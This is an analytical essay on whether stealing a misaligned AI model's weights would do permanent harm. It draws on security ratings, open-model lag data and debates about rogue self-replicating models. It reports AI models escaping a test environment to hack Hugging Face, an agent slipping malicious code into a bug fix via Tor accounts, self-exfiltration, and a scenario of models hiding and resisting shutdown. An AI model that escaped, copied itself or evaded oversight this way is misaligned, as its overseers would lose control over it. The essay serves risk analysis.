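# Is the theft of a misaligned AI model a permanent catastrophe? The objections and where they fail

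## What is the worry, and in what sense would the harm be permanent?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned during training. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more, stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model, which engineers call inference. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies keep the weights of their most capable models secret, partly to protect an expensive product and partly because they consider some of these models dangerous if misused.

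People who study catastrophic risks from AI worry about the theft of any model's weights, but they worry more about the theft of a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, whether or not anyone has noticed. Many of them conclude that such a theft would do permanent harm, because nobody can recall a copied file. Others think that the harm would fade, or that someone could contain it. They disagree partly about the facts of hardware, incentives and security, and partly about what "permanent" means.

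### What a thief gets

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND explained why the files are such an attractive target. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, whereas running such a model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). At that price, GPT-4's training bill would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief avoids the training bill but still needs hardware to run the model. He also needs to know the architecture (how the numbers in the files fit together), though RAND thought he might infer it from the files.

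A model run from copied weights has the same abilities and dispositions as the original, because the numbers and the arithmetic are the same. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the developer won't find anything missing.

A customer who uses a model through the company's service gets much less than a thief who has the weights. The model runs on the company's machines, so the company can log requests, block some of them, swap in a corrected version or close the account. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to Anthropic's models, and for about two weeks they could reach one called Mythos Preview. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. If the contractors had taken the weights, Anthropic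 could not have cut off their access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a post that when developers publish a model's weights openly, guardrails are hard to apply and use is hard to monitor, as Shepard and Eastland reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* (2026). Stolen weights present the same difficulties.

Weight theft also differs from distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. US agencies accused six Chinese firms of doing this on a large scale, as eSecurity Planet reported in *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation produces a new model with some of the original's skills, whereas a thief gets the original itself, including any aims its developer failed to find.

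### What misalignment adds

When someone steals a well-behaved model, the danger comes from the thief. Jeffrey Ladish directs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), he described how his group removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. A model without that training helps with whatever its owner wants, so the harm depends on whether he wants, for example, a weapon or a translator.

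The theft of a misaligned model is a problem even if the thief only wants a translator. A firm that steals a model to write its software will give it access to code, servers and passwords, because the model needs them to do the work. The model can then use that access to pursue its own goals, even if the firm doesn't intend this or know about it.

The developer's later repairs do not fix the stolen copy either. Suppose the company discovers the unintended aims six months after the theft and trains them away. Its customers can have the repaired model at once, but the stolen copy stays as it was when it was taken. The most the company can do is publish a warning, which the thief may not believe.

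Under Anthropic's own definition, a model can be misaligned even if it behaves well nearly everywhere. The definition, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), applies the term to particular computations in particular contexts, so a model can behave badly only under conditions that testing missed. Mowshowitz points out that one such condition could be the model's confidence that it is neither in training nor under test. A stolen model running on a stranger's hardware meets that condition about as well as any model could.

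The thief could also be the model itself. Anthropic lists self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out and operates independently, as one of eight pathways from misalignment to catastrophe. In July 2026 OpenAI models, one of which an insider described as misaligned, escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the start-up Hugging Face, as Business Standard reported in *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. The holder of a stolen copy may therefore be a state, a company, a criminal group, an individual or the escaped model.

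### How well do companies guard the weights?

Few leaks of leading AI models are publicly known, and those are old. In 2024 RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited news reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. As of late 2026, there is no publicly known theft of a flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Alexandra Alper of Reuters reported that in autumn 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked five American AI companies for data on every known attempt to access their model weights. Khanna warned that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity.

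OpenAI has had near misses. Early in 2023 a hacker got into its internal messages and took details of its designs, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI told its staff and board, but not the public or the FBI. The story came out only in July 2024, when the Honolulu Star-Advertiser carried *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too*. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The company said it had no indications that he took weights, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

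It is hard to say how reassuring this record is. Ladish argues that victims never detect most intrusions by states, because leaked lists of American intelligence targets contain many names missing from public disclosures. If a state stole a model and kept it to itself, outsiders would see much the same record as if no theft had happened.

The security measures are better evidence. RAND grades security on five levels. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 holds against capable criminal groups, level 4 against moderately resourced attacks by states, and level 5 against a top state that has made the company a priority. Two outsiders have made informed guesses about where companies stand. In early 2024 Ladish guessed that most leading companies were between levels 2 and 3. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on level 5 security, similarly estimated in *Security* (2025) that most were finishing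 level 2 and moving into level 3, a few had perhaps begun on level 4, and some lagged well behind.

Anthropic's own account is similar to theirs. In its *Risk Report* of February 2026, the company says it is protected against most non-state attackers, such as criminal groups and corporate spies. It caps the rate at which data can leave sensitive networks, which slows down anyone trying to move files of several terabytes, and it requires a second employee to approve access to the weights. It excludes from this claim any state programme that targets it specifically, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and insiders with persistent access to the systems that process weights. By August, as ai.rud.is interprets it, Anthropic was saying that no frontier developer, itself included, could stop such attackers. (Frontier models are the most capable in existence at a given time, including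 unreleased ones.) OpenAI has said that it built its security programme to guard against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states, as Khaleej Times reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026), but that statement doesn't show how much of this aim the company has achieved.

Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now recommends level 4 to the whole industry. One of the most capable states could still get past level 4 if it were determined. Anthropic also expects the weights to become harder to protect. New data centres come online with uneven security, and attackers' capabilities improve faster than defences mature. As companies vet customers more strictly and make distillation less profitable, stealing the weights becomes a relatively more attractive way to get an unrestricted model. So the least controversial part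 of the worry is probably that a capable and determined attacker could take the weights.

### From theft to a point of no return

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the safety practices of AI companies, argues that if the leading developer cannot keep critical models away from actors with poor safety practices, almost nothing else it does for safety matters. Much of that safety depends on how the company deploys the model. Developers watch outputs and limit which tools a model can use. Such precautions, which researchers call "control", aim to get useful work out of a model even if nobody is sure that it is aligned. A thief who takes the model does not get these precautions. Training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests is stored in the stolen weights, but the thief can undo it. The only safety properties that survive a theft are those the thief does not want to reverse, namely alignment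 itself and perhaps "unlearning", the deliberate removal of dangerous knowledge. Stein-Perlman therefore claims that it is much harder to make a critical model that can safely be stolen than one that its developer can safely deploy.

It is almost a matter of logic that a model that is safe even if stolen is at least as hard to make as one that is safe for its developer to deploy. Any model that would be safe in a stranger's hands is also safe for its developer to deploy, but the reverse isn't true. How much harder it is to make depends on how much of the safety comes from the way the model is deployed. For a misaligned model, nearly all of the safety comes from deployment, because the model is safe only while someone contains it or while it is too weak to do much damage.

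Ladish adds that the people who end up with stolen models would on average be less cautious than the people who built them. An actor under enough pressure to steal a model is unlikely to copy the careful control methods of the company it robbed, and may well scale the model up or retrain it in dangerous ways.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, followed the argument to its end. Segerie, of the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, had openly released models in mind as much as leaked ones. The ability in his title is that of a model which copies itself to new machines, pays for them, and changes itself to avoid detection and shutdown. His argument goes roughly like this:

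1. A model with this ability leaks, or its developer publishes it. People share the file over peer-to-peer networks, and from then on it is "torrented and undeletable".
2. The model rents its own hardware. Say a processor costs $1 an hour. A copy that reliably earns more than that can pay for itself and spend the surplus on further copies, so the number of copies grows exponentially until something limits it.
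3. Nobody can shut all the copies down. Switching off the internet would in time starve the cities. Rebooting every cloud provider would fail as well, because individuals could relaunch the model and copies could lie dormant on local computers. The model "only needs to persist in one place to spread again".
4. The copies that last are the ones best at lasting. Selection therefore favours capability and self-preservation, and eventually it changes the goals themselves.
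5. The surviving systems compete with people for energy and space, and people gradually lose control.

Segerie put the probability of this irreversible process at 60% if a model can adapt fully, including by hiding and resisting shutdown. This is one person's judgement, and it rests on a strong assumption. He allowed that early versions might be "very dumb" and that society could perhaps stop them. Other writers replied that rogue systems would improve more slowly than the developers' own. The second step also requires a copy to earn at least as much as its processor costs. A copy that earns 90 cents an hour on a processor that costs $1 an hour can't keep running unless somebody else pays.

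His evidence in 2024 was thin. GPT-4 could do a few of a dozen component tasks, and not reliably. More evidence came in July 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models. In ten of the runs, ai.rud.is reports, the models acted on their own against real targets on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent registered accounts over the anonymity network Tor, submitted malicious code inside a genuine bug fix, and used a second account to make the change look approved. A self-replicating model would need these skills. The runs did not test whether a model could also earn enough money to keep itself running month after month.

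Segerie relied on selection to produce bad goals in a model that might have started out harmless, which takes time and many generations of copies. The argument doesn't need that step if the model is already misaligned when it is stolen. Such a model already has bad goals, and may need only one holder careless enough to let it act on them.

### Three senses of "permanent"

"Point of no return" combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. The first, persistence of copies, is that nobody can ever know that every copy of the model's files is gone. RAND needed only this claim to describe a model as irreversibly leaked. Persistence of danger is the stronger claim that a surviving copy stays able to cause a catastrophe. The theft may also have a lasting outcome, a change that nobody can undo even if the copy later becomes harmless.

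Copies of the Meta model that leaked in 2023 must still be on many hard drives. They pose little danger, and hardly anyone minds them, because far better models are free to download. This proves little about a model that was dangerous to begin with, but it does show that permanent copies don't necessarily mean a permanent threat.

A stolen model can also do lasting harm without remaining dangerous for long. It might help start a pandemic in the third month after the theft and be obsolete by the twelfth, while the effects of the pandemic continue. Or the model might persist without ever causing anything irreversible. Segerie compares this kind of persistence to an endemic virus, which is expensive to police and impossible to eradicate.

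People who doubt that the theft would be a permanent catastrophe mostly grant persistence of copies. They offer four objections, and each starts from a world in which the copy exists:

- Newer models overtake a stolen one, so its power relative to the frontier declines.
- The holder may lack the hardware to run it at a scale that threatens anyone.
- The holder has selfish reasons to contain it, since a misaligned model endangers its owner and a secret copy is worth more than a shared one.
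- Aligned systems with more compute, money and legal freedom could defend against whatever the copy attempts.

If these objections are right, the stolen file survives but does not stay dangerous, because it can do less or someone keeps it in check. Lasting harm is harder to rule out, because the objector has to show that nothing irreversible happens early on, while the copy is still near the frontier. How long it stays there depends on how fast the frontier moves. Anthropic argues that the harm from an escaped model would probably be mitigated. Mowshowitz rejects that argument and sees no reason to presume that the escape of the company's strongest internal model would be anything other than quite bad.

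## How fast does a stolen model fall behind?

Stolen weights stay as they were on the day of the theft, while developers keep training better models. Some of these developers publish their weights, so within months anyone can download a model as good as the stolen one for free, and a little later a better one. On this view the theft may cause a few bad months but adds little to the dangers the world would have faced anyway.

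People who make this objection claim that the stolen copy loses power relative to newer models. Whether it becomes harmless is a separate question. Researchers can measure the loss, at least roughly, by comparing the best secret models with the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

### How far open models trail the frontier

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, scores models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model available and found the last day on which the frontier was not clearly better. That day was four months earlier on average. This method favours open models, because Epoch counted one as having caught up if it came out ahead in just 5% of statistical resamplings of the data.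 If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months.

In the same data, open models were 8 points behind on average, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, advancing 8 points takes about seven months, which fits the stricter count better than the generous one. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025, so this series shows no sign that open models are catching up.

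Epoch gives two reasons why its figures may understate the gap. Leading companies don't always release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. The second effect looks large. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on LessWrong, put the lag at roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, where developers can't see the questions.

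The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) saw the same thing in a single model. According to its Chinese developer's own benchmark results, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI used benchmarks it had chosen in advance, some of them private, and found a lag of about eight months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the lag at six months for GLM-5.2, an open model released in June. But on a private test of translating programs between programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6, only four months older, had scored 60%.

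Hacking is probably the most important skill for a misaligned model, which could use it to escape, spread and acquire resources. Open models have been catching up in this skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that they trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The most recent estimate, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is 6 to 7 months as of October 2026. The same page gives a lag of about 7 months for a very different skill, reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

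Each of these figures is the age of the frontier model that an open model has just matched, and the next match could take longer. yaroslavvb (2026) notes in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index, matching a model only 3.4 months older, when the best public model already scored 60. AISI similarly reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever observed, and that the lags it measured do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

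One early result suggests that the jump is hard to repeat. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that British and American evaluators ran in July 2026 on Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot was about to publish. They gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models turned 20 of these flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 turned none into such an attack. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, although it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. A thief who had one of those American models in July would have had an ability that nobody could get by downloading a model, whatever the average lag in months.

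Benchmarks also measure only what a model can do. An open model could match a stolen one on every test without sharing its hidden aims, so equal scores show only that the two are interchangeable as tools.

### The case of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Suppose someone had stolen it that day. Epoch's scores show what happened to its relative position.

| Release date | Model | Weights | Score |
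|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | secret | 150.0 |
| 6 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | open | 145.6 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | secret | 153.5 |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | open | 148.2 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | open | 151.6 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | secret | 158.2 |

A rival's closed model overtook GPT-5 after a little over three months, and an open model did so after eight and a half. CAISI's tests agree fairly well with this, placing DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April, at about GPT-5's level. The exact date when an open model caught up is uncertain because the margins of error on these scores are several points wide. Kimi K2.5 may already have matched GPT-5 in January, less than six months after GPT-5's release.

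This example gives a lag of eight and a half months, compared with Epoch's average of four to six, mainly because Epoch starts counting later, from when the frontier was last at the open model's level. The frontier had passed Kimi K2.6's level by 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so by Epoch's method Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind. Counting from GPT-5's release makes more sense here, because a thief could have used GPT-5 from that day on. I would read the published lags as lower estimates of how long a stolen model stays ahead of the free ones.

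### Cheaper hardware and cheaper training

The best open models still need expensive servers. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many months models that fit on one gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, trail the frontier. It fitted one trend line to the best small open models and another to the frontier, and measured the time between them. The lag was 6 to 7 months on three measures and 12 months on the fourth, LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

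Microsoft's Phi 4 was six months behind by one measure and at least eighteen months behind by another. When it came out in December 2024, it scored 57.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions, ahead of the 54% that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored in June. But in the LM Arena votes it ranked below the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. Epoch also allowed memory for only about 8,000 tokens of text at a time, which is little for a model that works on its own for hours.

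Training gets cheaper as well. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls to about a sixth each year. If hardware prices stayed the same, GPT-4's reported training bill of $78 million would fall to $13 million after one year and about $2 million after two. More companies could then build an equivalent from scratch, if they had the data and staff. The rate is disputed, and the title of another LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests it might be ten times as high. A commenter there adds that training compute has become a worse proxy for cost, because newer models also get their results by computing for longer when they answer.

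The price of using a model falls at a similar speed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that a given level of benchmark performance gets 5 to 10 times cheaper each year because of competition, better hardware and better algorithms. A thief with old weights benefits from the better hardware but gets none of the algorithmic improvements built into newer models. If he only wants cheap labour, he will eventually do better to download a newer open model. AISI's figures suggest this happens early. At advertised prices, a long hacking exercise cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

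### Why the frontier has to keep moving

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. Every year, better chips and algorithms lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more people can reach it, which is the access effect. They also improve the best model that a given budget can buy, which is the performance effect.

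In their example, a large company is the first to reach some new capability X. Later, a medium-sized company can afford to train a model with X, and eventually an individual can. By then the large company has models far beyond X, because the improvements that helped the individual also helped the company.

A stolen model has a fixed performance, s. If the leading company reaches performance f(I) by investing I dollars, its lead over the thief is f(I) − s. The access effect doesn't increase that lead. It gives more people the capability the thief has, which isn't reassuring if that capability is dangerous, because the theft becomes redundant only once the danger has spread anyway. The stolen model is outclassed only if someone has a better one, and that requires the performance effect.

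The two effects usually occur together, but one can occur without the other when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress has hardly mattered. Some dangerous skills may have ceilings too. If a model already writes fraudulent emails that fool nearly everyone, its successors can't do much better. A stolen model near such a ceiling would barely fall behind in that skill, however fast newer models improved at others.

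In general, though, the leaders have been pulling away. Pilz and colleagues note that the leaders also raise their own investment, so I grows along with f. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, a small fraction of what GPT-4 cost three years later. The leaders have also stopped publishing their best algorithms, and developers of open models may find it hard to keep up. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years.

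If he is right, a stolen model would fall behind its original developer just as fast but stay ahead of the free models for longer. That supports the defenders' side of the objection but weakens the claim that the theft adds nothing new.

The claim also depends on companies continuing to publish strong models. Transformer says Chinese companies are doing so "for now, at least", and in July 2026 the US government was debating how to respond to Kimi K3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to its next model, GLM-5.3. By October Epoch was listing it as the top open-weight model for hacking, so in that case the restriction delayed public release by about two months at most.

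### Models that nobody has released

The lags given so far are all measured from a model's public release. A thief who steals a model before then also has it for the time until release. Suppose he steals a model in January, a public model reaches the same level in July, and open models catch up six to eight months later. His model stays ahead of open models for 12 to 14 months. If the company never releases the stolen model, the lag starts only when another public model matches it.

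This matters because companies have reasons to hold back the models most likely to be misaligned. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a November Axios report by Madison Mills (2026), draws on more than two dozen sources. They said both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

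"Far more powerful" is hard to convert into months, and the sources are anonymous, but some of the evidence is public. Mills points out that unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face hack, and that an unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

Some internal models have a smaller lead. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and for generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company saw a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, though smaller than the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. It had no plans to release the model. A stolen copy of Model 2 would therefore have kept its full lead over public models until some other model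 was released.

Secrecy might also slow down the open models, because rivals can't distil a model that has no outside users. The size of this effect is unclear because nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation, as Transformer notes.

### Which models are worth stealing

Thieves can also foresee that a stolen model will fall behind. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post he describes as hastily written, Dave Banerjee doubts that the weights of a released model would fetch much money. A state might pay $100 million or more for them, but he gives three reasons why it probably shouldn't. He estimates that open models are only a couple of months behind. A thief who sold access to the model would struggle to match the prices of a company with far more hardware. And the weights reveal the model's architecture but little about how the company trained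 it.

He thinks unreleased models are different if they speed up AI research. He imagines OpenAI using a future GPT-8 internally that makes research five times as fast. A country behind in the AI race could steal the model, use it in its own labs and perhaps take the lead.

If Banerjee is right about what thieves want, the average lag is a poor guide to the thefts that will happen. A serious thief will target the models with the longest head start, including those their developers don't trust enough to release. He may also steal again. Banerjee suspects that a state might get only one chance, because companies would tighten their security after a theft, but says he wouldn't be surprised if it got many. Each new theft would bring the thief back to the frontier. If the stolen model is good enough at research and he has the hardware, he may not need a second theft, because he can use it to build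 its successor.

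## Does falling behind make a misaligned model harmless?

A stolen model that nobody improves falls behind the frontier, but this reduces only some of the dangers it poses. If a model can only do harm by outwitting the people and programs that defend against it, it becomes less dangerous as those defenders improve. Other dangers depend on the model's own abilities, which stay the same when somebody releases a better model.

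### Relative and absolute danger

A misaligned model that has fallen behind can still be dangerous. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, offered a reassuring comparison in 2024. He imagined the US and China racing to invent a weapon far more destructive than a nuclear bomb. Worrying about rogue self-replicating models, he wrote, is like worrying in that situation about North Korea's weapons programme, which will always be much smaller and will fall further behind as the others progress. The comparison is apt, but North Korea could still destroy a city with one of its bombs, even though its arsenal is far behind America's.

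Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, define a catastrophic capability in absolute terms, as one that is enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people, for example by developing new weapons of mass destruction. Because the definition doesn't refer to other models, a model that meets it on the day of the theft will still meet it five years later, unless the world has changed so that the same capability does less harm.

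Relative danger depends on the leading company's lead over the thief, f(I) − s, where s is the stolen model's performance. Absolute danger depends on whether s is above T, the level at which a model can cause a catastrophe. Training better models raises f, but this reduces the absolute danger only if somebody also uses those models to raise T, for example by patching software that the stolen model can attack. T is probably easier to raise for cyberattacks than for biological attacks, because a software company can patch millions of machines within days, and nobody can strengthen people's immune systems that quickly.

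OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives some idea of such thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token. Lower is better, and a model's score on a fixed set of texts does not change when other models improve. GPT-3.5, with a log-perplexity of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason productively in steps. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics. OpenAI stresses that it wasn't clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. So when someone steals a model, its developer may not know whether s is already above T.

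Some of the defenders are also people, who don't improve as fast as AI does. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that an AI needs to surpass enough human capabilities, but not all of them, to become very dangerous. If a stolen model can trick a clerk into approving a payment today, it can probably still trick him next year, unless a newer model checks his work.

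Some harms don't need a frontier model. Traditional computer worms such as WannaCry spread through flaws that their creators chose in advance, so patching those flaws stops them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that was run on open-weight models and adapts to the machines it reaches.

A sceptic can reply that absolute danger is a reason to worry about AI progress in general rather than theft, because open models will soon cross T too. As long as companies keep publishing strong models, the theft only brings the danger forward by some months. Losing those months matters most to the people who needed them to raise T.

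### Must a rogue model keep pace with the labs?

Ngo's comparison comes from an exchange in the comments under Segerie's post on self-replicating models. Segerie feared that such models would lead to a gradual loss of control. Ngo thought they would have too much to do. They would operate at the fringes of society and constantly fight off people trying to find them and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve themselves as fast as the leading companies improve their own models, with far less computing power. Once they were spending large sums, they would have to fool the police too. Ngo allowed that superintelligences could do all this, but considered the threat overrated for models around human level or slightly above. He worried more about the millions of other models, some of which may also be misaligned, that companies will deliberately put to work on sensitive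 tasks.

Another commenter asked why a model that is good at hacking would need to improve itself, since it could steal the companies' progress. If it could keep doing this, its lack of computing power would matter less.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to get safe work out of untrusted models, agreed with much of what Ngo said, but he worried that people might want to slow AI development down and that rogue models might then outpace the companies. Hjalmar Wijk of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made the same exception. He would be surprised if rogue models could compete with legitimate companies that have many more chips, unless something such as a slowdown or new regulation held those companies back.

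Ngo replied that a world able to agree on a big slowdown could also agree to throttle the rogue models. Greenblatt thought this likely, at maybe 60%, but not likely enough for comfort. Rogue models are harder to track and shut down than AI companies because they need no human employees, and they supply their own skilled labour, which companies are always short of. Ngo answered that the more labour such models have, the easier they are to detect. Greenblatt estimated that powerful AIs in the wild might make a serious slowdown attempt 20% less likely to work. If he meant a fifth, a 50% chance of success would fall to 40%.

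A slowdown at the frontier could let a stolen model catch up. Suppose the frontier gains 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, as it has recently. A stolen model starts 8 points behind and gains 3 points a year, an invented figure for a holder with little hardware. If the frontier companies keep improving at their recent pace, the gap grows by 11 points a year. If they all stop instead, the stolen model closes the 8-point gap in under three years. If nobody is improving the stolen model, the gap stays at 8 points during a pause.

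Whether Ngo or Greenblatt is right about throttling probably depends on who holds the model. Cloud companies can cut off a model that rents their processors, but not a state that runs the model in its own data centre, so a slowdown would have to include that state from the start. In Ngo's analogy, China could pressure North Korea to stop. This might work for a small state with a powerful patron, but it works less well if the patron stole the model.

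### If the frontier slows down

When Ngo and Greenblatt had this exchange, a pause was hypothetical. In 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI said it made these pauses because of the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its model Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

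In late September OpenAI paused training again after an agent in a supposedly offline training environment got onto the web and reached another company's chatbot, as Business Standard reported in *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Training restarted on 1 October without live internet access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, as Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* reports.

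None of these pauses would have helped a thief much. At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is less than two points, and one company's pause doesn't stop the others.

Longer slowdowns may follow. Pachocki believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he expects voluntary slowdowns to become common. At the end of November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and perplexity and other tests would show where the thresholds lie.

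Such limits would keep stolen weights valuable for longer. Suppose every major company agrees to stop at a certain perplexity, and someone steals a model that has just reached it. The stolen model then stays at the frontier until the companies raise the limit. Altman and Brockman want the limit to rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, so the model would still fall behind eventually, but only as fast as safety research advanced. The companies would stay at the limit longest if they could not show that their models were safe, which is also when a stolen model is most likely to be misaligned.

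Governments may also influence the pace of AI development. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that Altman and Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. Laws of this kind bind companies with offices and known data centres, but an escaped model or a criminal group with a stolen copy would ignore them.

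A long slowdown would therefore keep the stolen copy dangerous, because the copy was supposed to become harmless as newer models overtook it. The theft might also prevent the slowdown. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI. A rogue copy would make that argument much stronger. Companies would have to choose between pausing, which keeps the copy competitive, and racing ahead with models they don't know how to align. If they raced and lost control of a newer model, the theft would have had a lasting effect even if the stolen copy was obsolete by then.

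A theft might instead frighten people into slowing down. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed an escape by its own models. But as far as anyone knows, no weights left the company, so OpenAI could stop training without leaving an escaped model to compete with it. Greenblatt observed that serious rogue models are most likely to exist in worlds where misalignment is a big problem. Slowing down would be most valuable in those worlds, but a stolen model would make it harder.

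### If the stolen model builds its successor

So far the 3 points a year have been an assumption. A stolen model can improve only if it, or the people who hold it, can do AI research.

Clymer and colleagues would be most worried by AI agents that could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with little compute and the help of only a handful of people with generic technical skills. Little compute seems to mean under a hundredth of what the leading developers use for training. The agents might do this by improving their own algorithms, which would make them better at finding further improvements, or by generating training data, learning from it, and then generating better data. Clymer and colleagues call both routes speculative and say that AI may never cross this threshold.

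A leaked model that can improve itself could be like a "ticking time bomb", harmless at first and extremely dangerous after months or years. The difference between relative and absolute danger matters most in this case. If the threshold T lies 6 points above the stolen model that gains 3 points a year while the frontier gains 14, the model crosses T after two years. By then its gap to the frontier has grown from 8 points to 30, so anyone who judged the danger by the gap would have thought the danger was shrinking the whole time.

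There is now some evidence on how much research AI can do. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 and took part in more than 90%. Anthropic's analysis also covered more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time.

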